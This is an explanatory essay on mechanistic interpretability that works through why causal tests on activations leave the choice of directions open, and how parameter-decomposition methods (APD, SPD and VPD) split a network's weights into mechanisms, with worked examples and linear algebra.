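# Can Decomposing a Neural Network's Weights Fix Where One Mechanism Ends and Another Begins?

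## Why causal tests on activations leave the choice of directions open

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research aimed at explaining how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. Training produces the network's weights, a long list of numbers, but no account of what any group of them does. Researchers therefore look for mechanisms. A mechanism here is a part of the network's computation that does one job and is used on some inputs but not others. The parts that engineers design, such as neurons and layers, seldom correspond to one job each, so researchers have to work out where one mechanism ends and another begins.

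Most attempts to divide a neural network into mechanisms study its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. A newer approach, parameter decomposition, splits the weights instead. It arose because an experiment on activations can show that some region of the network's internal state matters for the output without giving any reason to divide that region one way rather than another.

### Activations, directions and weight matrices

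A neural network passes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The vector a layer computes for a given input is that layer's activation. Activations change with the input, whereas the weight matrices stay fixed after training.

An activation with d entries is a point in a space of d dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, and the amount of an activation h along a direction u is the dot product u·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Each neuron corresponds to one axis of the space, but most directions are at an angle to the axes and so combine many neurons. A subspace consists of all the points reachable by adding multiples of a few chosen directions, which form a basis of the subspace. For example,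 any two perpendicular directions on a tabletop form a basis for it, and there are infinitely many such pairs, all of which work equally well.

The simplest kind of weight matrix has rank one. It has the form UVᵀ, where U and V are vectors, and it turns an activation h into (V·h)U, which is U scaled by the amount of h along V. Every weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number of them needed.

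Researchers test whether a part of a network matters by removing it and running the network again, which is called ablation. To ablate a direction u, they subtract (u·h)u from the activation h, so that nothing along u remains. To ablate a rank-one piece of a weight matrix, they leave it out of the sum of pieces that makes up the matrix. If the output stays the same, the network probably did not need the part on that input.

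### Swapping a subspace

Ablation has a drawback. An activation with nothing at all along some direction may be one that the network never meets in ordinary use, and its behaviour there may tell us little. Many experiments therefore replace a part instead of removing it. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, which gives an activation h, and on a source input, which gives s. The next step is to overwrite the part of h that lies in some subspace with the matching part of s and let the network finish its computation. If the subspace has k dimensions, take k perpendicular directions of length one that span it and write them as the columns of a matrix Q. The matrix P = QQᵀ projects any vector onto the subspace, and the edited activation is

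h' = h + P(s − h).

Inside the subspace h' equals s, and outside it h' equals h.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a search method built on this operation. A researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, with named intermediate variables. Keeping the network's weights fixed, DAS then uses gradient descent to search for a rotation of the activation space such that swapping k of the rotated coordinates changes the network's output just as swapping the variable would change the algorithm's. The score is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

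Their smallest example shows why the rotation is needed. A linear network computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. Its second layer adds the results and subtracts 1.8, and a positive total means "true". Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. An algorithm that stores the two inputs separately outputs "true" when its first variable is replaced with the source's value. Swapping the network's first neuron instead gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". If we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate, and rotate forward again, the total is 0.08, which means "true", as the algorithm predicts.

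The method also worked on trained networks. One network classified whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. DAS found subspaces for the two equality relations with a perfect score, while a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60. In BERT, an early language model whose activations have 768 entries, 256 rotated dimensions carried whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "mammal"), and another 256 carried whether a negation was present, again with a perfect score. More recently, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies DAS to how language models choose pronouns.

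Now take a different basis of the same subspace. Any such change replaces Q by QR, where R is a k-by-k rotation (possibly with a reflection), so that RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Then

(QR)(QR)ᵀ = QRRᵀQᵀ = QQᵀ = P.

The projection is the same matrix as before, so h' is unchanged for every base and source. The rest of the network, however nonlinear, then produces the same output, so if one basis gets a perfect score, all of them do.

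How much this leaves open depends on k, the dimension of the subspace. When k = 1, only the sign of the direction is free, so a one-dimensional DAS result does single out a direction. A plane leaves one angle open, and a k-dimensional subspace leaves k(k − 1)/2, or 32,640 for the 256-dimensional subspace in BERT. The training objective has the same value for every rotation of the vectors within the subspace, so the particular vectors the software returns are arbitrary and depend on the training run. This is still true in *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods of this kind, which saves computation by learning only the k vectors that span the subspace.

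DAS is designed to find subspaces, so this is not a fault in the method. Any finer division requires a further hypothesis, and Geiger and colleagues tested one. They trained a second rotation inside each subspace they had found, to see whether it would split into representations of the individual inputs. The entailment subspace split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. The equality subspace did not split, and its scores stayed at about 0.5, roughly chance. The apparent representation of entailment was therefore two separate word representations, and the first perfect score had been compatible with either reading.

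Even the choice of subspace depends on assuming beforehand that the right change of coordinates is a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption and proved that if any invertible map is allowed, then under fairly weak conditions any network matches any algorithm perfectly. With such maps, they scored 100% on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Restricting the maps to linear ones keeps the test from becoming empty, but researchers have to add that restriction themselves. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a swap can also have exactly the intended effect on behaviour and still give a false picture of the mechanism.

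### Removing one direction at a time

The rotation argument applies to swaps of a whole subspace. Tests on single directions give different numbers in different bases, but they don't settle which basis to choose. Suppose an output depends on two activation coordinates, a and b, as 3a + 4b. Removing one unit along the direction (p, q) then lowers the output by 3p + 4q.

| Basis | First direction | Effect | Second direction | Effect |
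|---|---|---|---|---|
| The axes | (1, 0) | 3 | (0, 1) | 4 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | 4.95 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 |
| Rotated by about 53 degrees | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |

Each basis contains directions that affect the output, and in each the squares of the two effects add up to 25. An experimenter who happened to start from the second basis would correctly report one strong direction and one weak one.

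The third basis puts the whole effect into one direction. Preferring it for that reason relies on a criterion, "as few effective directions as possible", that did not come from the ablations. Which basis meets this criterion also depends on the output one measures. For a second output equal to 5a, the effects are 5 and 0 on the axes but 3 and −4 on the third basis, so the criterion now favors the axes.

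Researchers cannot test every direction, because there are infinitely many off the neuron axes, as the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) points out. They need a criterion for choosing among them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats this criterion as something the researcher specifies. A researcher may look for directions whose values are statistically independent or, under a different criterion, for directions whose values shift under interventions.

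### Where nonlinearity narrows the choice

The example above is linear, but real networks are not, and their nonlinearities limit how freely one can change the axes. In a purely linear layer, one can multiply the activations by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the next weight matrix, so no set of axes is special. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which of these changes remain possible when the layer ends in a nonlinear function applied to each entry. For ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged, one can only reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive factors. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds that GELU and SiLU, two smoother functions, allow only the reordering.

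Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on image classifiers. They multiplied the weights of one layer by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy dropped much less when the matrix only reordered and rescaled neurons than when it was a random rotation. In a second experiment, they measured the share of units that respond to a concept people can name. This share fell as they rotated away from the neuron axes, except in networks with no activation function at the layer being tested.

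A ReLU layer therefore has special axes, but each axis need not be one mechanism. Godfrey and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starts do not match neuron for neuron, even after the best reordering and rescaling, which is consistent with information being spread over several neurons. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the main activation vector (to which each layer adds its results) does not pass through a function like ReLU entry by entry, although normalisation steps break the symmetry in a different way.

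Single-direction tests can also distinguish between bases when the later computation is nonlinear. The best evidence comes from *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each prompt, Ma, Mei and Sala took the sixteen most active directions, kept or removed random subsets of them, and measured how closely the effects of single directions added up to the effect of the subset. They then repeated the test after rotating the sixteen contributions among themselves in a way that preserves their sum.

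The learned directions were more additive than the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the sum of single effects left a median of 2% of the variation unexplained for the learned directions and 12% for the rotated ones. This causal test on activations therefore does separate one basis from another. The difference comes entirely from nonlinearity in the later computation, because Ma and colleagues prove that every basis is perfectly additive if that computation is linear apart from a constant. The alternatives tested were also weak, since they were random mixtures of the learned directions, and a dictionary of another size might have done just as well. Additivity is also a criterion that somebody has to choose, though it is a sensible one for predicting joint effects from single ones.

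### The case for looking at the weights

If activations do not determine the units, information about how the network uses them might. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the safety organisation Apollo Research, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) distinguish "features of the activations" from "features of the model". Features of the activations help to describe the statistics of a layer's activations, while features of the model are the units the network uses in its own computation. Chughtai and Bushnaq claim that methods that study each layer's activations in isolation will tend to find features of the activations.

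One of their examples is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that approximates x². The next weight matrix has a single output, so it reads only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, and the nine perpendicular directions don't affect the result. That direction can be identified from the next weight matrix but not from the activations alone. They concede that this case is easy once one thinks to check that matrix, and they give a harder one in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, using ten neurons for each with heavy overlap. Sparse autoencoders would probably split the small subspace spanned by each group of ten neurons into directions that look meaningful but that the network does not use.

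Another example has four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. A sparse autoencoder with four dictionary entries will learn one entry per object, because then only one entry is active at a time, whereas separate entries for colour and shape would need two. The dictionary has the wrong units if later layers read colour and shape separately, but the network might instead use the combined units. The activations of one layer are the same in both cases, so they can't show which units the network uses.

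Readers of the post objected that one can test a feature by changing it and seeing whether the output responds as expected. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that this gives some evidence about whether a direction is causal, but does little to distinguish a true feature from a direction close to it. They also agreed that theirs was "not a knockdown argument". Another reader pointed out that the x² direction can be recovered from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations. This seems right, and it limits what the post establishes. Its examples give a reason to use information about the later computation, but gradients and transcoders also carry some of that information. Transcoders are wide, sparse replacements for a layer, trained to imitate what the layer does to activations, and Chughtai and Bushnaq expect the ordinary versions to run into similar problems.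 Weights are attractive because they contain the whole computation, but Chughtai and Bushnaq also acknowledge the drawback that they far outnumber the entries in an activation.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this into a method called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). They string all the weights of the target model, the trained network under study, into one long vector and look for mechanisms in the same space. Suppose a language model has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single vector in the space of weights implements it. On inputs that call for the fact, changing the weights along this vector changes the output. On all other inputs, one could set that part of the weights to zero without noticeably changing the output. A vector proposed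 as a mechanism is called a parameter component.

Braun and colleagues had a further reason, feature splitting. When given a larger dictionary, sparse methods replace one broad unit with several narrow ones, and there is no obvious place to stop. For example, if a layer only applies a linear map to a d-dimensional space, a transcoder can describe it with more and more units, each narrower than before. But parameter components must add up to the original weights, and they argue that this would limit the description to a single d-dimensional component.

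APD searches for individually simple components that sum to the target model's weights, with only a few used on each input. It is unclear whether these criteria are enough, since the rank-one pieces of a weight matrix can also be rotated among themselves without changing their sum. In the podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan asked Sharkey, one of the method's inventors, whether the approach relies on there being one true decomposition or simply finds the nicest one available. Sharkey said he had not quite made up his mind. For a given network, the more definite question is whether the criteria on the weights pick out one decomposition or leave many that meet them equally well.

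## How the criteria become an algorithm

The criteria on the weights must be exact enough to compute before anyone can tell whether they pick out one decomposition. Three methods express them as formulas: APD (January 2025), Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD, June 2025) and adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD, May 2026). The methods share most of the criteria and differ mainly in how they determine which components the network needs for a given input and how hard they test that result.

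### Four criteria

The vector θ contains all the target model's weights, and f(x | θ) is the model's output on an input x. A decomposition consists of parameter components P₁ to P_C, each a vector with as many entries as θ, and a rule for deciding which of them matter on each input.

Parameter faithfulness is the requirement that the components add up to the original weights:

P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C = θ.

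This rules out very little by itself, because one can choose every component but the last at random and let the last one make up the difference.

Minimality requires that as few components as possible matter on any one input. Alone, it would favour the useless answer that the whole network is a single component, since only one component would then matter on any input. Simplicity counts against that answer by requiring each component to use as little computational machinery as possible. Braun and colleagues measure this machinery by adding up the ranks of a component's weight matrices over all layers, so a simple component reads from and writes to few directions in few layers.

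They derive both requirements from one quantity, the number of bits it takes to describe which parts of the network an input uses. Naming one of C components takes log₂C bits. Stating how strongly it acts takes a further α bits for each unit of its rank, where α is the chosen precision. The cost for an input x is therefore

Σ (log₂C + α · rank of Pᵢ), summed over the components that matter on x.

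The log₂C term penalizes the number of components in use, and the rank term, weighted by α, penalizes their complexity. At α = 0, the shortest description treats the whole network as one component. As α approaches infinity, every component is reduced to rank one. The network doesn't determine α, so a researcher who chooses its value also chooses how finely the network is divided.

Mechanistic faithfulness concerns the components that do not matter on an input. If the network really makes no use of them there, one should be able to remove all of them, or some of them, or a fraction of each, without changing the output. Give each component an importance gᵢ from 0 to 1 and an ablation mask mᵢ, the factor by which a test run scales it. The requirement is then

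f(x | m₁P₁ + … + m_C P_C) ≈ f(x | θ) for every choice of masks with gᵢ ≤ mᵢ ≤ 1.

A component with importance 1 has to stay whole, while a component with importance 0 may have any mask from 0 to 1.

Removing all the unimportant components together and checking the output once would be easier, but it is not enough, because two components can cancel each other. Suppose a network outputs 5 on some input, where component A adds 2 to the output and component B subtracts 2 from it.

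| Mask on A | Mask on B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 |

Removing both A and B leaves the output at 5, so a test that only removes them together would count both as unimportant. Removing either one alone changes the output by 2, so under mechanistic faithfulness both count as important on this input. The possible masks for A and B form a square, and joint removal tests only one corner of it. For ten unimportant components, the masks form a ten-dimensional cube, and joint removal tests only one of its 1,024 corners.

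*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which introduced VPD, gives an extreme example of a decomposition that passes the joint test. Each training input gets its own low-rank component, which reproduces the model's output on that input and has importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. A final component, equal to θ minus the sum of the others, has importance 0 on every input. The components sum to θ, each input needs exactly one of them, and removing the rest together leaves the output intact. Yet they amount to a lookup table of the training data, which one could build without looking inside the network. This decomposition fails a test that removes components in any combination, because the output on one input generally changes if a test run leaves in another input's component, or half of the final one.

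Braun and colleagues had already described a similar case in the APD paper, with unrelated expert networks in place of single inputs, and had stated the any-combination condition. Checking the condition directly was impractical, so APD only estimates whether it holds.

The strict condition also means that explanations of single inputs can be combined to explain the model's behaviour on many. If one set of components suffices for input x₁ and another suffices for x₂, the two sets together should reproduce the output on both inputs, because the extra components on each input are unimportant ones that have been left in.

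All of this assumes that a network's mechanisms add together in weight space, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. The assumption holds approximately in current theories of how a network can compute more functions than it has neurons, but they consider it an empirical question whether it holds in realistic networks.

### APD: full-size components and the k largest attributions

APD starts with C components, each as large as the target model, and adjusts them by gradient descent. A faithfulness loss, the mean squared difference between the original weights θ and the sum of the components, keeps the two close. The biases, the constants that layers add to their results, stay together as one component that is always in use.

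To estimate how much a component matters on an input, APD runs the target model and computes gradients. For the output fⱼ, the gradient ∂fⱼ/∂θ lists how fast that output changes with each weight. Its dot product with Pᵢ estimates how much the output would change if one removed Pᵢ. The component's attribution is the root mean square of these estimates over the model's d outputs:

Aᵢ(x) = √[ (1/d) Σⱼ (∂fⱼ/∂θ · Pᵢ)² ].

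For a model with two outputs and estimates of 3 and −4, the attribution is √(25/2), or about 3.5.

This takes one backward pass for each output, which is much less computation than running the network with every combination of components removed. But a gradient describes only small changes, and removing a component can be a large one. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as a weight rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat, and the weight is now 3. The gradient is 0, so a component that supplies the entire weight gets an attribution of 0, even though removing it would reduce the output from 1 to 0. According to Braun and colleagues, attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, can saturate in a similar way.

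APD next keeps the k components with the largest attributions, adds them up to a new weight vector κ(x), and runs the network a second time with only those weights. The minimality loss is the distance D between the two outputs:

L_minimality = D( f(x | θ), f(x | κ(x)) ).

Reducing this loss trains the selected components to reproduce the original network's output without the others. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained certain hidden activations to match the original network's, because the components might otherwise produce the right output through a different computation.

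Gradient descent can't minimise rank directly, because rank is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so APD uses a substitute to measure simplicity. Any matrix is a sum of perpendicular rank-one pieces whose strengths are its singular values λ. APD penalises the sum of λᵖ over all the matrices in the selected components, with p between 0 and 1. This is a spectral p-norm, also known as a Schatten norm, raised to the power p. It favours low rank. With p = 0.5, for example, a rank-two matrix with two singular values of 1 has a penalty of 2, while a rank-one matrix of the same overall size, with a single singular value of √2, has a penalty of 1.19.

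The complete loss adds the three parts with coefficients that the researcher has to choose:

L = L_faithfulness + β · L_minimality + α · L_simplicity.

Memory is the most obvious difficulty, because each component takes up as much of it as the entire target model. In the worst case Braun and colleagues give, the number of components would grow in proportion to the number of weights N, so memory would grow as N².

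APD is also sensitive to k, the number of components it selects. If an input uses three mechanisms and k is 2, two components have to do the work of three. If k is 5, training pushes the two extra components to share the work of the other three. Braun and colleagues loosened this constraint by selecting the largest attributions across a whole batch of inputs, so one input could use more components than another. But the total for the batch was still fixed, and on some batches it exceeded the number of mechanisms the inputs used, so APD spread single computations over several components.

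Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that APD recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks only within a very narrow range of settings. They also criticise how abruptly APD selects components. The minimality loss sends gradients only to the k selected components, so a component that the attributions wrongly leave out gets no correction from that loss on that input.

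The third difficulty is shrinkage. The penalty on λᵖ falls when a component loses rank, but also when it shrinks without losing rank. At p = 0.5, the penalty is 1 for a single singular value of 1, and 0.95 for a singular value of 0.9. In two versions of a toy network that squeezes its inputs through a narrow layer, APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but had only 89% and 94% of the right length. Other components then have to supply the missing part, because the total must still equal θ, so the simplicity penalty works against parameter faithfulness.

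Braun and colleagues tentatively attributed this shrinkage to the penalty. In another toy network, they attributed most of the shrinkage to the batchwise selection. They also tried penalising the attributions directly, without k, but this worked less well and they could not identify why.

### SPD: learned importance and random masks

SPD works with smaller pieces. It splits each weight matrix W separately into rank-one subcomponents:

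W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ.

Each subcomponent reads the activation along V and writes the result along U. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, whereas a full-size copy takes about 2.4 million. There can be more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix. SPD needs this because networks can store more features than a layer has dimensions, by using directions that are not quite perpendicular (superposition).

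SPD has no separate simplicity loss because every subcomponent already has rank one and lies in a single matrix. These constraints also mean that SPD splits a mechanism that has higher rank or spans several layers into multiple subcomponents, which someone has to group afterwards. SPD uses the same faithfulness loss as APD.

The larger change is in how SPD decides which pieces an input needs. It replaces the gradient estimate and the fixed k with a learned number g for each subcomponent on each input, the causal importance. This number states how far the subcomponent must stay in place. SPD turns it into an ablation mask with the help of a random number r, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1:

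m = g + (1 − g)r.

Take three subcomponents with importances 1, 0 and 0.4, and suppose that r is 0.5 for all of them. The masks are

1 + 0 × 0.5 = 1,

0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5,

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

If r were 0.1, the masks would be 1, 0.1 and 0.46. In training, each subcomponent gets its own r. A subcomponent's mask is never lower than its importance, so an importance of 0.4 means the subcomponent can run at anything from 40% to 100% of its strength and the output should stay the same. Goodfire, the company behind VPD, writes that a good subcomponent has one specific role and "can otherwise be removed (or not!)".

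With the masks in place, SPD runs the network on the weights W' = Σ mᵢUᵢVᵢᵀ and measures how far the output has moved:

L_stochastic = average of D( f(x | W'), f(x | W) ) over S random draws of r.

In the experiments, one draw per training step was enough, because training takes many thousands of steps and so covers many combinations. Masking every subcomponent at once makes this loss noisy, so SPD adds a second version that masks one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged.

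Because the masks are drawn at random, the cancelling pair from the table produces an error. If A and B both had importance 0 and SPD used g as the mask, it would remove both and the error would be 0. With separate random masks, the output varies around 5 and the mean squared error is 0.67. Training can reduce this error by raising the importance of both components or by changing the components themselves.

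Reconstruction alone would not make anything sparse. If every importance were 1, no mask could ever fall below 1 and the output would never change. SPD therefore penalises

L_importance = Σ gᵢᵖ, summed over all subcomponents.

In sparse autoencoders, the corresponding exponent normally has to be 1 or less. With p = 2, splitting one feature of strength 1 into two of strength 0.5 would halve the penalty, from 1 to 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that splitting a subcomponent in SPD would instead double the penalty, because both halves would still be necessary and each would have an importance of about 1.

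A simplified case shows how the two losses settle on a value of g. Let one subcomponent contribute an amount a to a single output, use the squared error, and leave out the layer-by-layer loss. The average error under random masks is a²(1 − g)²/3. With a penalty of βg (that is, p = 1), the total is smallest at

g = 1 − 3β/(2a²), or at 0 if this is negative.

Bushnaq and colleagues used β = 0.003 for one of their toy networks. At that value, a subcomponent with a = 1 gets an importance above 0.99, one with a = 0.1 gets 0.55, and any with an effect below about 0.067 gets 0. A subcomponent therefore counts as "needed" when its effect is large enough to outweigh the penalty β, which the researcher chooses.

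How much this matters depends on the network. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that in an idealised setting, any β just above zero would make the desired decomposition the best one. In that setting, training is noiseless, numerical precision is unlimited, and mechanisms not needed for a given input have exactly no effect on the output. The last condition fails in a network with superposition, where those mechanisms still affect the output slightly.

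SPD cannot measure importance directly either, because that would require running the network with every combination of masks. Instead, it trains a predictor, called the causal importance function, alongside the subcomponents. In the original version, each subcomponent has its own tiny neural network, which in most experiments has a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. Its only input is the amount of the activation along V, and it clips its output to between 0 and 1. Since the mask m depends smoothly on the predicted importance g, the gradient of the reconstruction loss passes through the mask and trains the predictor too.

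These choices remove most of APD's difficulties. The sparsity penalty acts on g, not on the size of the weights, so it does not directly shrink them. An importance of 0.95 lets a test run weaken a subcomponent by up to 5%, but the subcomponent keeps its full length. Even a subcomponent with importance 0 usually has a mask above 0, so gradients reach it on almost every input and can correct mistakes. The coefficient β replaces k as the setting that controls sparsity, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that its exact value matters much less.

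The small predictors have a blind spot, however, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out. 

If the word "bank" occurs twice in a text, a predictor that processes each token separately has to give a subcomponent the same importance at both occurrences, although the later one probably matters more for the output. The paper therefore adds a small attention layer that lets the predictor compare tokens before it assigns importances.

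A subcomponent can also have high importance even when removing it alone would not change the output, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part. Suppose either of two subcomponents is enough to produce an output, so the output is lost only if both are removed. Mechanistic faithfulness then requires one of them to have an importance of 1, but it can be either one.

### VPD: masks chosen to do the most damage

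VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and mask formula. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split 24 of its weight matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, and allotted 38,912 subcomponents to them.

Learned subcomponents never sum exactly to the original matrix. VPD therefore gives each matrix a catch-all component for the difference:

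Δ = W − Σ UᵢVᵢᵀ.

Parameter faithfulness now holds by definition, but this proves little, because the lookup table also had a leftover component that made its sum correct. The requirement is meaningful because of how VPD treats Δ. VPD fixes Δ's importance at 0, so test runs can include any fraction of it, and the output should stay the same each time. Because Δ can have any rank and might hide a good deal of computation, VPD also penalises the squares of its entries.

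A single transformer predicts all the importances. It receives the activations that enter all 24 matrices, 27,648 numbers for each token, and returns 38,912 importances. Unlike the target model, it can also use later tokens. It has eight layers, a width of 2,048 and roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the target model.

The predictor is much larger than the network under study, which may look suspicious because, with sparse autoencoders, a very complicated rule for when a feature is active raises doubts about whether the network represents that feature at all. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues maintained that their approach should in theory work with any way of predicting importance. This claim is reasonable as long as the test runs are strict, since they check the predictions. The claim would fail with a lenient test, because in the lookup table the choice of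 component carries all the information about the input.

Random masks turned out to be too weak a test for language models because they mostly test the average case. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone, they could still find permitted masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. For the cancelling pair A and B, the mean squared error is 0.67 under random masks but 4 under the worst permitted mask. The gap widens with the number of subcomponents. Suppose 5,000 unimportant subcomponents each raise an output by 0.01 and another 5,000 lower it by 0.01. Under random masks the effects nearly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.3. Keeping only the subcomponents that raise the output gives an error of 50.

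VPD therefore adds adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser chooses the masks that do the most damage while the important subcomponents stay in place:

L_adversarial = max over r of D( f(x | W'), f(x | W) ), with m = g + (1 − g)r as before.

The optimiser works by gradient ascent. It computes how the error changes with each r, moves every r a small step in the direction that increases the error, resets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, and repeats. For the cancelling pair with importances of 0, starting masks of 0.6 on A and 0.5 on B give an output of 5.2, which is slightly too high. Raising the mask on A and lowering the mask on B both increase the error, so the masks move to 1 on A and 0 on B, and the output reaches 7. Gradient descent then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the error under these masks. If the importances of A and B rise to 1,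 no damaging mask remains.

Starting this search from scratch at every training step would take a lot of compute, so during training VPD carries the values of r over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per step. It keeps a separate value for every place in the batch and every position in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues call this efficient but "not principled", because the search could get stuck at masks that are no longer the worst. For evaluation, they start from new values, take more steps and use the same r for all inputs in a batch. Sharing the values directs the search towards faults that recur across inputs rather than noise specific to one input.

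A second loss still uses random masks, which keep training from stalling early on and from neglecting the average case. Each test run masks a random selection of the 24 matrices, which covers both the whole-network and the single-layer versions from SPD.

VPD also lowers the exponent p in the sparsity penalty linearly over 400,000 training steps, from 2.0 to 0.4, so p is 1.2 halfway through. The table shows the penalty for a single subcomponent at different stages of training.

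| Importance g | Cost at p = 2 | Cost at p = 1 | Cost at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Minimality concerns the number of subcomponents in use, and at p = 0.4 the penalty is fairly close to a count of them. Optimisation is easier at p = 2, but small importances add almost nothing to the penalty and so tend to persist. In the simplified case above, a subcomponent with an effect of 0.05 gets an importance of 0 when p = 1, but 0.22 when p = 2.

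A drawback of setting the exponent p below 1 is that the final decomposition could depend on the order in which subcomponents drop out early in training. The slope of the penalty grows without limit as g approaches 0, so a subcomponent that has reached 0 tends to stay there.

The full loss has five terms.

| Term | Criterion | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Output error under adversarial masks | Mechanistic faithfulness | 0.5 |
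| Output error under random masks | Mechanistic faithfulness | 0.5 |
| Sum of gᵖ | Minimality | 0.0002 |
| Extra charge for subcomponents in frequent use | Simplicity | 0.0001 |
| Mean squared entry of Δ | Parameter faithfulness | 10,000,000 |

The output errors are KL divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. The size of a coefficient is a poor guide to its influence on the result. At the end of training, the Δ term made up about 24 of a total loss of 24.6, yet Bushnaq and colleagues report that its coefficient can vary by large factors with little effect. The small coefficient on the sum of gᵖ is among the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the output poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are in use at once. Bushnaq and colleagues usually retune this coefficient and the learning rates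 for a new model. They are not confident that any of their losses is the best choice.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), one of two successors from that year, changes the tests again. It keeps the adversarial masks but applies them to target data, the inputs that the researcher wants to explain. It doubles the penalty on importance for other inputs, and it steadily shrinks subcomponents that are not needed for any input in the batch.

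*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) instead compares the output of each weight matrix with a reconstruction,

ŷ = Σ gᵢ(Vᵢ·x)Uᵢ,

where x is the activation that enters the matrix. Here g scales the contribution itself, whereas in SPD and VPD it only sets the lower limit of the mask. Taken alone, such a reconstruction tests one combination of masks per input, so two subcomponents that cancel each other at the matrix's output could both have an importance of 0.

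## What the criteria can and cannot select: the mathematics

For small matrices, one can work out by hand how many decompositions satisfy the criteria equally well. The number depends on more than the matrix, and can be exactly one, a few, or infinitely many.

### Adding up to the weights

Take a weight matrix W of rank r and split it into r rank-one pieces. Write the vectors U₁ to U_r as the columns of a matrix U, and V₁ to V_r as the columns of a matrix V, so that W = UVᵀ. For any invertible r-by-r matrix R,

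W = UVᵀ = (UR)(VR⁻ᵀ)ᵀ,

because (VR⁻ᵀ)ᵀ is R⁻¹Vᵀ, and R and R⁻¹ cancel. The columns of UR and VR⁻ᵀ define r new rank-one pieces with the same sum. For example, the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, is the sum of (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ and (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ. It is also the sum of (1, 0)(1, −1)ᵀ and (1, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ.

R has r² entries. Reordering the pieces makes no substantive difference, and r of the numbers in R only lengthen each U while shortening its V, or the reverse, which leaves r(r − 1) numbers free. For a 768-by-768 matrix of full rank, that is 589,056, almost as many as the matrix's 589,824 entries. It is also twice the number of angles that a swap leaves open in an activation subspace of the same dimension. Decompositions that may have more pieces than the rank, as in SPD and VPD, have even more freedom.

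The same ambiguity arises wherever people factor matrices. *Identification and Recovery of Linear Dynamics from Partial Trajectories* (2026) gives a condition under which partial observations of a system determine a matrix of starting states, at least locally. The two factors of that matrix are still determined only up to an invertible change of basis like R.

Singular value decomposition is a standard way to remove this freedom. It requires the reading directions V to be perpendicular to one another, and the writing directions U as well. If the singular values all differ, only one set of pieces meets this requirement. But the mathematician imposes the requirement, and the directions a network actually uses need not be perpendicular.

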